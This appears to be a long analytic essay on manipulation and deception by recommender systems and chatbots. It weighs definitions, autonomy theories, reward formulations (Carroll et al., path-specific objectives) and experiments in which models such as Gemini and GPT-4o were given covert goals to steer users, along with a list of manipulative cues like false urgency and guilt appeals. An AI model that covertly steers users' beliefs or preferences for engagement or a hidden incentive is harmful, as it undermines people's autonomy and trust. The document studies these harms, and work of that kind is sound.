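- The short-sighted app maximises its score on the next clip only. Its viewer starts with a credence of 0.7 that crime is rising, so a crime clip is the better choice from the start, and his credence soon reaches 0.9.
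- The tutor tells pupils that it will teach them physics, and scores a point for every correct answer.

| | Planner | Short-sighted app | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive, intent and covertness | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Benefit through a faulty mental state | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Intentional deception | Not deception | Not deception | Not deception |

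In the usual sense, deception requires the deceiver to intend someone to believe something the deceiver believes is false. The planner intends the viewer to believe something false, but it doesn't deceive in this sense because it has no belief about whether crime is rising. This definition is therefore a poor fit for systems that choose messages only by their effects.

*Alignment of Language Agents* adapts its definition of deception from research on animal signals. The definition requires neither belief nor intent. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant something that is false. Withholding a signal can also be deceptive. By this definition, both crime apps deceive, as does the financial adviser who passes on only good news. His client buys the fund, which would be sensible if his silence meant that there was no bad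 news.

The short-sighted app is harder to classify. It benefits from the viewer's false belief, since he finishes more clips, but it would choose the same clips if they had no effect on what he believes. Because it strengthens the belief only as a side effect, it seems closer to the aviation authority whose accident reports frighten a passenger than to the adviser. But if the company tested several short-sighted versions and kept this one because people watched more each month, that choice would restore the causal path through viewers' beliefs. The definitions should then apply to the company and the app together.

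*Alignment of Language Agents* acknowledges that its definition of manipulation may be too broad. A novel that plays on the reader's emotions or a joke that depends on a brief false belief could count. The paper accepts this because, for safety purposes, it is better to know about too many cases than too few.

### What to compare the viewer with

To say that the app harmed the viewer, we need to know what would have happened to him otherwise. His initial beliefs are the simplest comparison but a poor one, because people change their minds without any recommender, often for good reasons, and a news app should change some of its readers' beliefs.

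Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a second comparison, with "natural shifts". Ideally, these are the changes a person would undergo if they could see all the available content and choose freely. Since nobody can observe these changes, the researchers instead use those that would occur under a recommender that picks content at random.

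They measure a system's distance from a baseline by how much less users would enjoy its recommendations if they had the baseline preferences. The same measure works for the viewer of the crime clips: ten crime clips score 8.0 given the credences they produce and 5.0 given his initial credence, so the distance is 3.0. The distance for ten gardening clips is 0.

The random baseline is less informative in this example. If the random recommender picks crime and gardening with equal probability, he has an 83 percent chance of seeing at least four crime clips and ending at 0.9 anyway, so most of the harm would count as natural. If the recommender instead draws from a catalogue in which only one clip in fifty is about crime, he has an 82 percent chance of seeing none. Whether the app counts as having harmed him therefore depends on the catalogue, which the company controls.

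Carroll and colleagues tested their approach on simulated users, who were easier to predict if they had certain preferences. The users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Of the three recommenders, one maximised long-term engagement, a myopic one considered only the next choice, and the third planned for the long term but also tried to satisfy the users' initial and natural preferences.

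| Average total engagement, judged by | Myopic | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system raised engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to serve. Its recommendations were worthless by the users' initial standards. The myopic system had a similar but weaker effect, so limiting a system to planning one step ahead doesn't make it harmless.

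Carroll and colleagues say the penalty slightly reduces engagement, but the reduction is almost 30 percent relative to the unpenalised long-term system. The penalised system's good scores on the other two measures are less impressive because it was trained on those measures. The researchers designed the simulation to reward changing users, and they acknowledge that real platforms may differ.

Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to estimate how the users' preferences would change under a new recommender. The estimates differed from the true values, sometimes substantially, but still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. A company could use such a model to forecast how a recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. The accuracy of the forecast would depend on the model's assumptions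 about how preferences determine choices.

### When the change is learning

Designers can also remove the incentive to change users, rather than penalise the change. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The crime app would then receive a reward of 0.5 for every crime clip, however worried the viewer became, so it would show gardening clips instead. The prediction has to exclude the effect of earlier posts, for instance by estimating how many clicks each post would get on its own.

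In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this idea. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action could easily cause harm there. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. They train the system as if the delicate part followed a baseline that the system's actions can't affect. The baseline can be the current state, a forecast of how that state normally changes, or what would happen under a policy the designers trust.

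They illustrate this with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing on it, and the robot can push him into a river. If the designers treat his position as delicate, the robot calculates as though he will stay where he is. Pushing him then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, the robot will use the short path.

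The same numbers could apply to an automated tutor. An easy quiz earns 1 point, and an advanced lesson earns 10 if the pupil understands the basics. Teaching the basics earns nothing by itself. If the designers treat the pupil's understanding as delicate, the tutor calculates as though the pupil will never learn the basics, so it gives the quiz. It would offer the advanced lesson only to pupils who had already learned the basics elsewhere. The method therefore stops the tutor from teaching the basics, for the same reason that it stops the recommender from pushing its users.

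The natural-shift baseline has a similar problem. Someone who watches random videos probably won't learn why heavy and light bodies fall together, so a good physics course would take him far from his natural beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some harmless systems, because designers can't list every acceptable change in advance. A designer could add "learns physics" to the list, but would then be deciding which beliefs the system may promote.

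Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that users stay the same. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, Farquhar and colleagues assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see. Their method slowed the resulting drift without noticeably reducing the recommendations' accuracy, but couldn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method therefore also requires stability, their term for side effects on the delicate part being unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but note that a system could radicalise a user without any incentive to do so if the content he finds most interesting also happens to radicalise him.

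The test from the tobacco case, adapted to incentives, is whether the incentive would survive if the user knew the selection rule. The crime app's incentive would not, because a viewer who knew the rule would keep a credence of 0.5, and gardening would be the better choice for any number of clips. A pupil who knows that the tutor chooses lessons to raise his score can still follow a proof, so the tutor's incentive remains.

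This test works for beliefs but not for cravings. Ward and colleagues give the example of a recommender that can earn its reward either by matching a user's taste or by showing addictive content. A user can know exactly why the recommender keeps offering him addictive clips and still watch them. The test also doesn't cover a recommender that changes the standards a user would apply when judging what has happened to him.

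### Slow influence and the EU AI Act

The European Parliament's 2023 amendments to the AI Act would have banned "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Franklin and colleagues recommended defining these techniques by incentive, intent and covertness. They also wanted the law to cover preferences, because a system might distort a preference now and change behaviour only much later. A rule about behaviour alone would not cover the adviser's first five calls, and neither would KBE, the logic for the trust-building seller.

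Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that the final law covers harms that build up over time, but thinks it is unlikely to prevent the harm that long conversations with a chatbot can do. A chatbot could reinforce a user's low mood over months through remarks that each seem insignificant. The causal models explain part of the difficulty, because an investigator who examined one remark would have no later reward to trace it to.

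Krook also doubts that transparency rules will help much. He cites evidence that labels telling users they are talking to a machine can make them trust it more. Such a label also doesn't show how the source chose the message, just as the tobacco committee's name on a pamphlet didn't.

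## A viewer who approves of the change afterwards: whose endorsement counts

A man watches one political video every evening for ten evenings. An app chooses between ordinary videos, which he scores at 1, and extreme ones, which he scores at −1. After two evenings of extreme videos, his taste changes, and he scores extreme videos at 3 while still scoring ordinary ones at 1. The app shows him ten extreme videos, and on the last evening he says he has never enjoyed the videos so much.

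The obvious complaint is that the app changed him in a way he wouldn't endorse, but by the last evening he does endorse it. The complaint is incomplete until it specifies whose endorsement counts, and there are at least four candidates:

- the earlier self, who judges the whole series before it starts
- the later self, who judges it after it ends
- the self just before each step, who judges only that step
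- an informed self, who knows how the influencer produced the change

The fourth differs from the others in knowledge rather than in time, so any of the first three selves could also be informed.

| Who scores the videos | Ten ordinary videos | Ten extreme videos |
|---|---|---|
| The first self scores all ten | 10 | −10 |
| Each evening's self scores that evening's video | 10 | 22 |
| The final self scores all ten | 10 | 30 |

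In the middle row, the extreme videos score −1 on each of the first two evenings and 3 on each of the other eight, for a total of 22. On those first two evenings he would rather have watched something ordinary, so an app that needed his approval for every video could not have changed him this way. The total counts those objections, but the later evenings outweigh them. Over four evenings the two plans would tie at 4, and over five or more, changing him gives the higher total.

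### What the person would have resisted

The scores are for videos, and a person can enjoy a video while resenting how he came to enjoy it. John Christman's account of autonomy, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), concerns the way a desire develops. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. In short, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it
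2. her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection
3. her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception

Christman wrote mainly about preferences and left open whether the conditions also apply to beliefs, but they give the right results in the stories of the pupil and the client. The pupil can attend to everything his physics teacher does and has no reason to resist. The client would have resisted if she had noticed that her financial adviser passed on only good news.

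The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar idea from Alan Strudler, who says it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". His test and Christman's can give different results for the viewer. The viewer would have objected if he had known what the app was doing, so his new taste fails Christman's first condition. But two evenings of extreme videos might have changed his taste even if he had known, in which case Strudler's condition isn't met.

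Christman looks at the history of a desire because a person's present approval may be a product of the influence. Robert Young had proposed that people are autonomous if they still identify with a desire after learning where it came from. Christman objects that conditioning can be strong enough to survive this knowledge. A viewer who was told exactly how the app had changed him might be grateful to it. Asking whether the desire fits the rest of his character doesn't help either, since, as Christman points out, a brainwashed person's whole life can be coherent.

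The encyclopedia separates ordinary manipulation, such as a guilt trip, from the "global" kind in debates about free will, where somebody reprograms all or most of a person's mental states at once. Long, gradual influence could use ordinary methods and still change a person so much that they keep few of the attitudes that would have made them object.

Mele objects that the rationality condition covers only past reflection. Suppose the viewer reflected sensibly while his taste was forming, and the videos have since made him unable to question it. The taste would still count as his own under the three conditions. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require present rationality as well.

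The first condition also leaves open how much of the process the person has to attend to. Someone who attends to one evening at a time may find nothing to resist, even if a summary of the whole month would have horrified him.

Some critics want an objective list of influences that destroy autonomy. Christman replies that for any process on such a list, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to help her quit is a mild example. But the first condition seems too strict about children. A girl who fights her parents over every piano lesson, and swears that she will never like music, may grow up to love it. She resisted the development of this love while fully aware of it, so the love isn't autonomous by that condition.

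In his later work, Christman asks whether the person would feel alienated from the trait, meaning that she would judge it to have no place in an acceptable story of her life. *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy* (Quante, 2012) examines this condition. The condition handles the pianist better, because she isn't alienated from her music. However, it gives more authority to the later self, and the viewer isn't alienated from his videos either.

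### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same choice for AI systems that serve a person over time. The usual model of such a system is a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and one reward function for the system to maximise. Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world.

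For a plan of H steps, the total in the middle row of the table is:

sum of R(θₜ, aₜ) over steps t = 0 to H − 1

R(θₜ, aₜ) is the score that the person in state θₜ gives to action aₜ (the full notation also includes the state of the world before and after the action). The extreme videos get −10 if θₜ is replaced throughout by θ₀, the person's initial state, and 30 if it is replaced by the final state.

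Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The viewer's situation is ambiguous because ten ordinary videos are best by his original preferences, while ten extreme ones are best by his changed preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what the system should maximise.

| Notion | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
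|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each step | It can pay to turn the person into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | It can lock in bad preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have become without the system | It gives up on improving those selves, and can still lead to bad influence |
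| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, provided that he develops just as he would have without the system | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one step ahead | Quick influence, such as clickbait, still pays |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer selects | The designer has to decide which self is right |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Often only inaction is acceptable |

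A plan is "unambiguously desirable" (UD) if every reachable self scores it at least as high as doing nothing. ParetoUD then picks a UD plan that no other UD plan beats for one self without doing worse for another.

Suppose the viewer would watch ordinary videos if the app did nothing. Under the real-time and final notions, the app should show him extreme videos. Under the privileged notion, it should do so only if the designer privileges the changed self, and under the other five it should show ordinary videos. Whether this favours the five depends on the taste he starts with. If somebody else had already changed his taste, an app that maximised his initial or myopic reward would keep showing him extreme videos. Asking him again every month wouldn't help, because he would give the same answer.

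A person's initial self can also be a bad judge of his future. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he never gets round to it. An assistant that maximises his initial reward will push him into poetry, where he is miserable, and keep him there. The natural shifts notion has the same flaw, since without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. Both approaches also change him, although they were meant to remove the reason for changing people.

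A system following ParetoUD would leave Derek alone, which seems right, but also almost everybody else. A therapist following the same rule couldn't help a patient who would, in even one of the states he might reach, prefer not to have had the therapy. Carroll and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, people should reconsider whether to build the system.

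They argue that current methods already rely on an unstated choice of judge. Training recommenders on long-term engagement resembles the real-time notion, and training chatbots on ratings people give after reading a reply resembles the final notion.

### The same scores for a conspiracy and a workout

Adding up the scores of different selves assumes that they all use the same scale. The viewer's first self could have protected himself by scoring extreme videos at −8 instead of −1. Their real-time total would then have been 8, below the 10 for ordinary videos. But if his later self responded by raising his own score from 3 to 4, the total would be 16. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the two selves could keep exaggerating their scores in response to each other forever. They remain neutral on whether such comparisons between selves make sense.

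Even on a common scale, the scores can leave out what matters. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the system exposes him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. In another example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Like Bob, she scores the nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she changes these scores to 100 and −100, even for times when she is tired.

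The two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the scores can imply both that the system should leave Bob alone and that the trainer should nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right, because it could be paternalistic. Their argument requires only that some pair of cases have the same numbers and different verdicts. The teacher and the adviser are another such pair, since their targets' credences can pass through the same six values.

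One could object that the model leaves out relevant facts. Suppose Diana hired the trainer in January, when she was well rested, and told it to ignore her complaints, whereas Bob never asked anyone to introduce him to conspiracy theories. In January, Diana approved of the influence itself, which is different from scoring a nudge on a particular evening. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express preferences about changing from one cognitive state to another. They also doubt that designers could collect every relevant fact in practice.

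### Deferring to a later belief

Choosing between selves is in some ways easier for beliefs than for tastes, because a belief can be true or false and both selves presumably want true ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system could score each action as the person would if his beliefs were correct, though this requires someone to know which beliefs are correct. Such scoring would help the viewer who watched ten clips about crime, since he wouldn't want them if he knew that crime was falling.

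Philosophers have studied a version of the problem that doesn't require this. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which tells people to treat their future selves as experts. If Cr₀ is a person's credence now and Cr₁ her credence later, it requires:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Under the Reflection principle, a viewer who learns that she will later believe a claim A to degree r should believe it to degree r now. Her present credence then equals the average of her possible later ones, as it did for the judge who knew how the prosecutor had designed his test. *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* interprets the principle as a limit on how people can reflectively endorse their future selves as believers.

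As a general rule, Reflection requires too much deference to one's future beliefs. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample. In one, by David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it shouldn't become 99 percent sure now. Reflection also fails when people expect to forget. A man eating spaghetti knows that by next year he will give only a 10 percent credence to having eaten it tonight, but he has no reason to doubt now that he is eating it. A target of slow influence may likewise forget where a belief came from and be unable to reassess it.

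van Fraassen (1995) replied to his critics, noting that most of their examples resembled Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, in *Reflections on reflection*, argue that the principle is less counterintuitive than it looks once properly interpreted. As Briggs explains their view, it describes somebody who may misjudge evidence but is as likely to give it too much weight as too little. Others say when deference is appropriate: Ned Hall requires that the later self respond rationally to true evidence, Simon Evnine that her beliefs improve, and Adam Elga that the earlier self trust her future memory and judgement.

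Briggs makes these qualifications exact. Reflection holds if the person is certain that everything she learns will be true and that she will update on it by Bayes' rule, using her present conditional credences. If she isn't certain, she should correct for the error she expects:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which she expects r to exceed, on average, the credence her later evidence will support. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, but he can persuade her completely either way. If she learns that he will make her certain of heads, her credence in heads should be 0.95, since there is a 90 percent chance that he knows and, if he doesn't, an even chance that he guesses right. D is therefore 0.05, the difference between certainty and 0.95.

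The tobacco industry produces a much larger D. In the earlier example, it saw two data points each round and reported one against the link with cancer whenever it could. Suppose someone starts with even odds on the link and knows this rule, but also knows that her later self will forget it and take every report at face value. She then learns that after 100 rounds her later self will be at least 99 percent sure that cigarettes don't cause cancer. This is almost certain to happen if they don't, but it also has a probability of about 0.96 if they do. Learning it should therefore raise her credence that they don't only from 0.5 to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.96), or about 0.51.

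If the later self were going to remember the selection rule, the earlier self should defer to her completely. The endorsement condition for beliefs is therefore that an earlier self who knows the rule must be willing to adopt the later self's credence on learning what it will be. This agrees with the condition about a wrong model of the source, but it applies before the influence starts. The adviser's client fails to meet it, because learning that six calls will raise her credence to 0.94 would give her no reason to move from 0.2.

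The physics pupil easily meets the condition because he can trust his teacher's method even if he expects her demonstrations to fail. If he learns that honest demonstrations will leave him 99 percent sure of her claim, he should be 99 percent sure of it now.

As with the aviation authority's accident reports, failing the condition isn't enough for manipulation, because the influencer must also rely on the error.

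### A series that nobody would approve in advance

An app that needed the viewer's approval for every video couldn't have changed him with two evenings of videos he disliked, but it could change him gradually. Suppose the app has four levels of political video, from news reports at level 0 to calls for violence at level 3. The viewer gives his highest score to videos one level above what he is used to, and his score falls by 1 for every level away from that. After a few weeks at a new level, he is used to it.

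| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to level 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Used to level 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Used to level 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Used to level 3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

At each stage, the viewer scores his usual level at 0 and the next one at 1, so he approves of every step. But his original self scores level 3 at −1, below the news reports he started with. An app that always shows him what he currently likes best will move him to level 3 without planning ahead or overruling him.

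Each self's preferences are consistent. Approval of each step doesn't amount to approval of the whole change, because a different self judges each step, by a standard the previous step has changed. The final self can't correct this, since he now scores the news at −3.

Beliefs can drift in the same way if the influencer changes whom the target trusts. Someone who reads only a national newspaper may try a columnist it quotes, then a blogger the columnist recommends, then a forum the blogger recommends. At each stage she has a fair reason, by her own standards, to trust the next source, though she would have dismissed the forum at the start.

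Many pupils would reject the end of a mathematics course if they saw it at the beginning. A ten-year-old who has just accepted negative numbers may find it absurd that −1 has a square root. He changes his standards for what counts as a number several times before he accepts this, and he approves of each change. His earlier self's rejection of the last step therefore doesn't show that anyone has manipulated him.

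A better test is to describe the whole series to the viewer's first self, including how it will change his standards. He would probably refuse even the level 1 videos, though he would enjoy them, because he would know where they led, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. The pupil could be told that he will come to believe something that now sounds absurd, through steps he can check as he goes. He might not want to do the work, but he has no similar reason to distrust the person he will become.

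### When the earlier self is a poor judge

The pupil's case is easy because even at the start he can see that checking a proof is a good way to form beliefs. Other kinds of education change what a person counts as evidence. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors believe that people may choose their beliefs. She thinks studying there would make her 90 percent sure that God exists. If she learned that this was going to happen, Reflection would require her to be 90 percent sure already, which seems wrong.

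Briggs describes three ways she might see the university. If it is a trap that ruins her standards, she shouldn't defer to her later self. If it teaches her to notice a kind of evidence, perhaps emotional, that she has been bad at gathering, she should defer. If it does some of both, she should partly correct for the error she expects. The same lectures and the same final credence are compatible with all three. Briggs admits that the second reading has limits, since the principle can't accommodate an education that gives her good reason to doubt Bayesian updating itself.

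Even an informed student isn't a neutral judge of what university will teach her, because she judges it by the standards it would change. A medical student who believes only in herbal remedies might distrust everything her training will teach her about clinical trials, however fully somebody explains it. If her refusal settled the matter, an honest lecturer would count as manipulating her. Her later gratitude can't settle it either, because a cult recruit may be just as grateful, and a cult that won its recruits over completely would then never count as manipulative.

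A charge of manipulation is hard to sustain if the informed earlier and later selves both approve, as with the physics pupil, and strong if both object. The adviser's client would probably object both before and after, although a large enough profit might lead her later self to accept what happened. The pianist, the medical student and the convert have earlier and later selves who disagree, so endorsement doesn't settle whether they were manipulated.

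Asking the earlier self narrower questions helps in such cases. The agnostic may be a poor judge of whether God exists, and perhaps of religious experience, but she can judge a recruiter who introduces her only to contented graduates. She would want to meet the ones who left. She can also ask whether students may argue with the professors, and whether they can leave without losing all their friends. A convert could answer these questions too, without agreeing with her about God.

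Suppose she gets satisfactory answers but still thinks the university would ruin her standards. She enrols anyway, because she would like to believe in God. If she never resists what happens to her there, and nothing interferes with her reflection, her later faith would count as her own under Christman's conditions, extended to beliefs. By Briggs's principle, though, knowing in advance that she will have this faith gives her no reason to think God exists.

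## Experiments with people: what belief change can and cannot show

Applying any of these conditions to a real conversation requires measuring them. Experimenters usually start with belief change, because they can ask people how strongly they believe a claim, let them talk to an influencer, and ask again. The difference between the two answers is the belief shift. On a scale from 0 to 100, the financial adviser's client and the physics pupil can both shift by 74 points, so an experiment on manipulation has to measure something else as well.

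### How a message persuades

One candidate is the way the message works. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion by AI systems into two kinds on this basis. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An AI system's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

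1. It is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to undermine people's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

Unlike Susser and his co-authors, whom they quote, El-Sayed and colleagues don't require manipulation to be intentional or covert.

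The definition doesn't settle the adviser's case, which depends on whether passing on only good news counts as misrepresenting information. El-Sayed and colleagues note that rational persuasion can cause harm when people lack important information. In their example, someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy, but nobody is hiding the allergy.

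They also admit that the two kinds are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame the client about his body in the same conversation.

### A conversation compared with a set of cards

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, built a large experiment on this framework, though their definition adds that the influencer acts deliberately. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). They divided participants at random into three groups of roughly equal size:

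- **Explicit steering:** the model had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had a covert goal and instructions not to deceive anyone, and nobody told it to use the cues.
- **Cards:** participants read a fixed set of cards and didn't talk to a model.

Each conversation had at least five exchanges. In the policy studies, the model argued for or against a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that often leaves people groggy and a slower one that doesn't.

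Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. For people who were neutral or already leaned towards the model's side, Akbulut and colleagues counted whether the belief grew stronger, and for people on the other side, whether it "flipped" across the midpoint. They didn't use the size of the shift, so a move from 45 to 55 counts as a flip but a move from 5 to 45 doesn't, although it is four times as large. The belief threshold in the model of the crossbow dialogue has the same problem.

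Participants then had two chances to act. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see a professional adviser and stake extra money on the funds they had chosen. In the health studies, they could ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

The results are odds ratios relative to the cards. For example, if 40 percent of a chat group and 25 percent of card readers changed sides, the odds would be 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, so the odds ratio would be 2. The table shows which differences were statistically significant.

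| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Both chat groups above cards | Both chat groups above cards, explicit steering highest | Non-explicit steering below cards |
| Belief flipped | Both chat groups above cards | Both chat groups above cards | Explicit steering above the other two groups |
| Acted in principle | Both chat groups above cards | No difference | No difference |
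| Committed money | No difference | Both chat groups above cards | No difference |

Changes in belief often did not match changes in behaviour. Talking to the model made people more willing to sign a petition but no more willing to donate, and in the health studies it changed some beliefs but neither kind of behaviour. Participants in India were more likely to act in the policy and health studies, even though their beliefs strengthened less often.

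The comparison with the cards has an important limitation, because the cards were one-sided too. In the finance studies, each fund had three favourable cards and three unfavourable ones. The risky fund's favourable cards included the claim that it looks for the next Apple or Amazon while the company is still small, and its unfavourable cards included the claim that many of its companies are losing money. Card readers saw only the favourable cards for one fund and the unfavourable cards for the other, which is close to what the adviser does to his client.

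Selection was therefore present in all three groups, and the odds ratio mostly cancels it out. If the cards had misled people as badly as the model did, the ratio would have been 1. The experiment measures only what a conversation adds to the effect of one-sided information. The result also depends on how persuasive the cards are. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, worked unusually well, and Akbulut and colleagues think this may partly explain the model's weak results on health.

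### More cues, but no more changed minds

To measure manipulation separately from its effects, Akbulut and colleagues counted eight cues in the model's replies:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, or turning people against some group
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

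The researchers used another language model to count the cues and checked its judgements against human annotations of 499 replies. Those replies were about public policy, so the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering.

The explicitly steered model used manipulative cues in more than three times as many of its replies as the other version did. But in those same policy studies, it was no better at changing beliefs or behaviour.

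Among the individual cues, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, while maligning others and casting doubt on the person's environment were correlated with more. These correlations are exploratory, since the researchers didn't correct for testing many of them at once. Causation could also run the other way if the model appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

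The list also has no cue for leaving things out. The adviser could make all six calls, and the teacher could give all six lessons, without using any of the eight cues. Both would then have a cue count of zero and a belief shift of 74.

### Advice from an assistant with a hidden incentive

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared manipulative language with belief change in everyday advice. The 1,035 participants, from the US and the UK, each picked a question such as "Should I start investing?" and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Before and after the discussion, they rated a related statement. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

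In four of the six groups, the assistant had a hidden incentive and instructions to steer the user secretly towards it. The incentive was harmful in two of these groups, such as making a lonely user more dependent on the assistant, and prosocial in the other two, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. In the remaining two groups, a neutral assistant gave balanced pros and cons. Within each pair of groups, one assistant tailored its replies to the user's personal profile and the other didn't.

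The prosocial groups are useful because they separate concealment from harm. Successful secret steering towards a healthy choice would count as manipulation under KBE, the logic for the trust-building seller, but not under a definition that required harm. Shen and colleagues likewise ask whether an influence is manipulation before asking whether it is wrong.

Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. Eight of the nine resulting scores had practically no correlation with the size of the belief shift. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which would account for only about 2 percent of the variation. They conclude that such tools classify language but don't predict its effects.

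Some of this could be measurement error, because two trained annotators in the same study chose the same label for the assistant's tactic in only 55 percent of turns. If people can't agree on whether a tactic is present, counts of it won't predict much.

The average shift was 15.7 points regardless of direction, so a user who moved 20 points away from the assistant's goal adds as much to the average as one who moved 20 points towards it. The figure also includes people who just didn't put the slider back in quite the same place, and it pools all six groups, including the two with a neutral assistant. The study's standardised effect size of 0.148, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, suggests an average net movement of only about 3 points, though the groups had goals in different directions. The clearest sign that the steering worked is that people in the harmful groups had about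 twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The predictions correlated with the actual shifts at between 0.38 and 0.46, far better than the detection tools did. But the best model was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Always predicting no change would have given an average error of 15.7 points, and two of the four models did worse than that.

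### Warnings during the conversation

If a belief shift depends on the target not knowing what the influencer is doing, telling her should reduce it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 488 people in the US. The assistant ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and always had a harmful hidden incentive. After its third reply, one group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a labelled reply to see the words that used the tactic, the tactic's name and the incentive behind it.

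| | People | Average belief before | Average belief after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 250 | 37.5 | 52.8 | 15.3 |
| Warnings | 238 | 35.5 | 38.8 | 3.3 |

Here a positive shift always means movement towards the assistant's goal, unlike in Shen and colleagues' average. The warnings reduced the shift by 78 percent, which is the most direct evidence in these experiments that belief change can depend on what people know about the influencer.

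The assistant may not have caused the full 15.3-point rise, because participants chose from topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people rate again. But this affects both groups, so it can't easily explain the 12-point difference between them.

That difference is harder to interpret. The condition about a wrong model of the source keeps the messages fixed and changes only what the target knows. Here the messages changed too, because the assistant adapted to each user and was instructed to back off when it met resistance. People may also distrust anyone whose replies are labelled "manipulative". A useful control would attach similar warnings to an honest tutor's replies. If her pupils' belief shift also fell by 78 percent, the result would show only that people heed warnings. Smith and colleagues didn't include an honest or neutral assistant.

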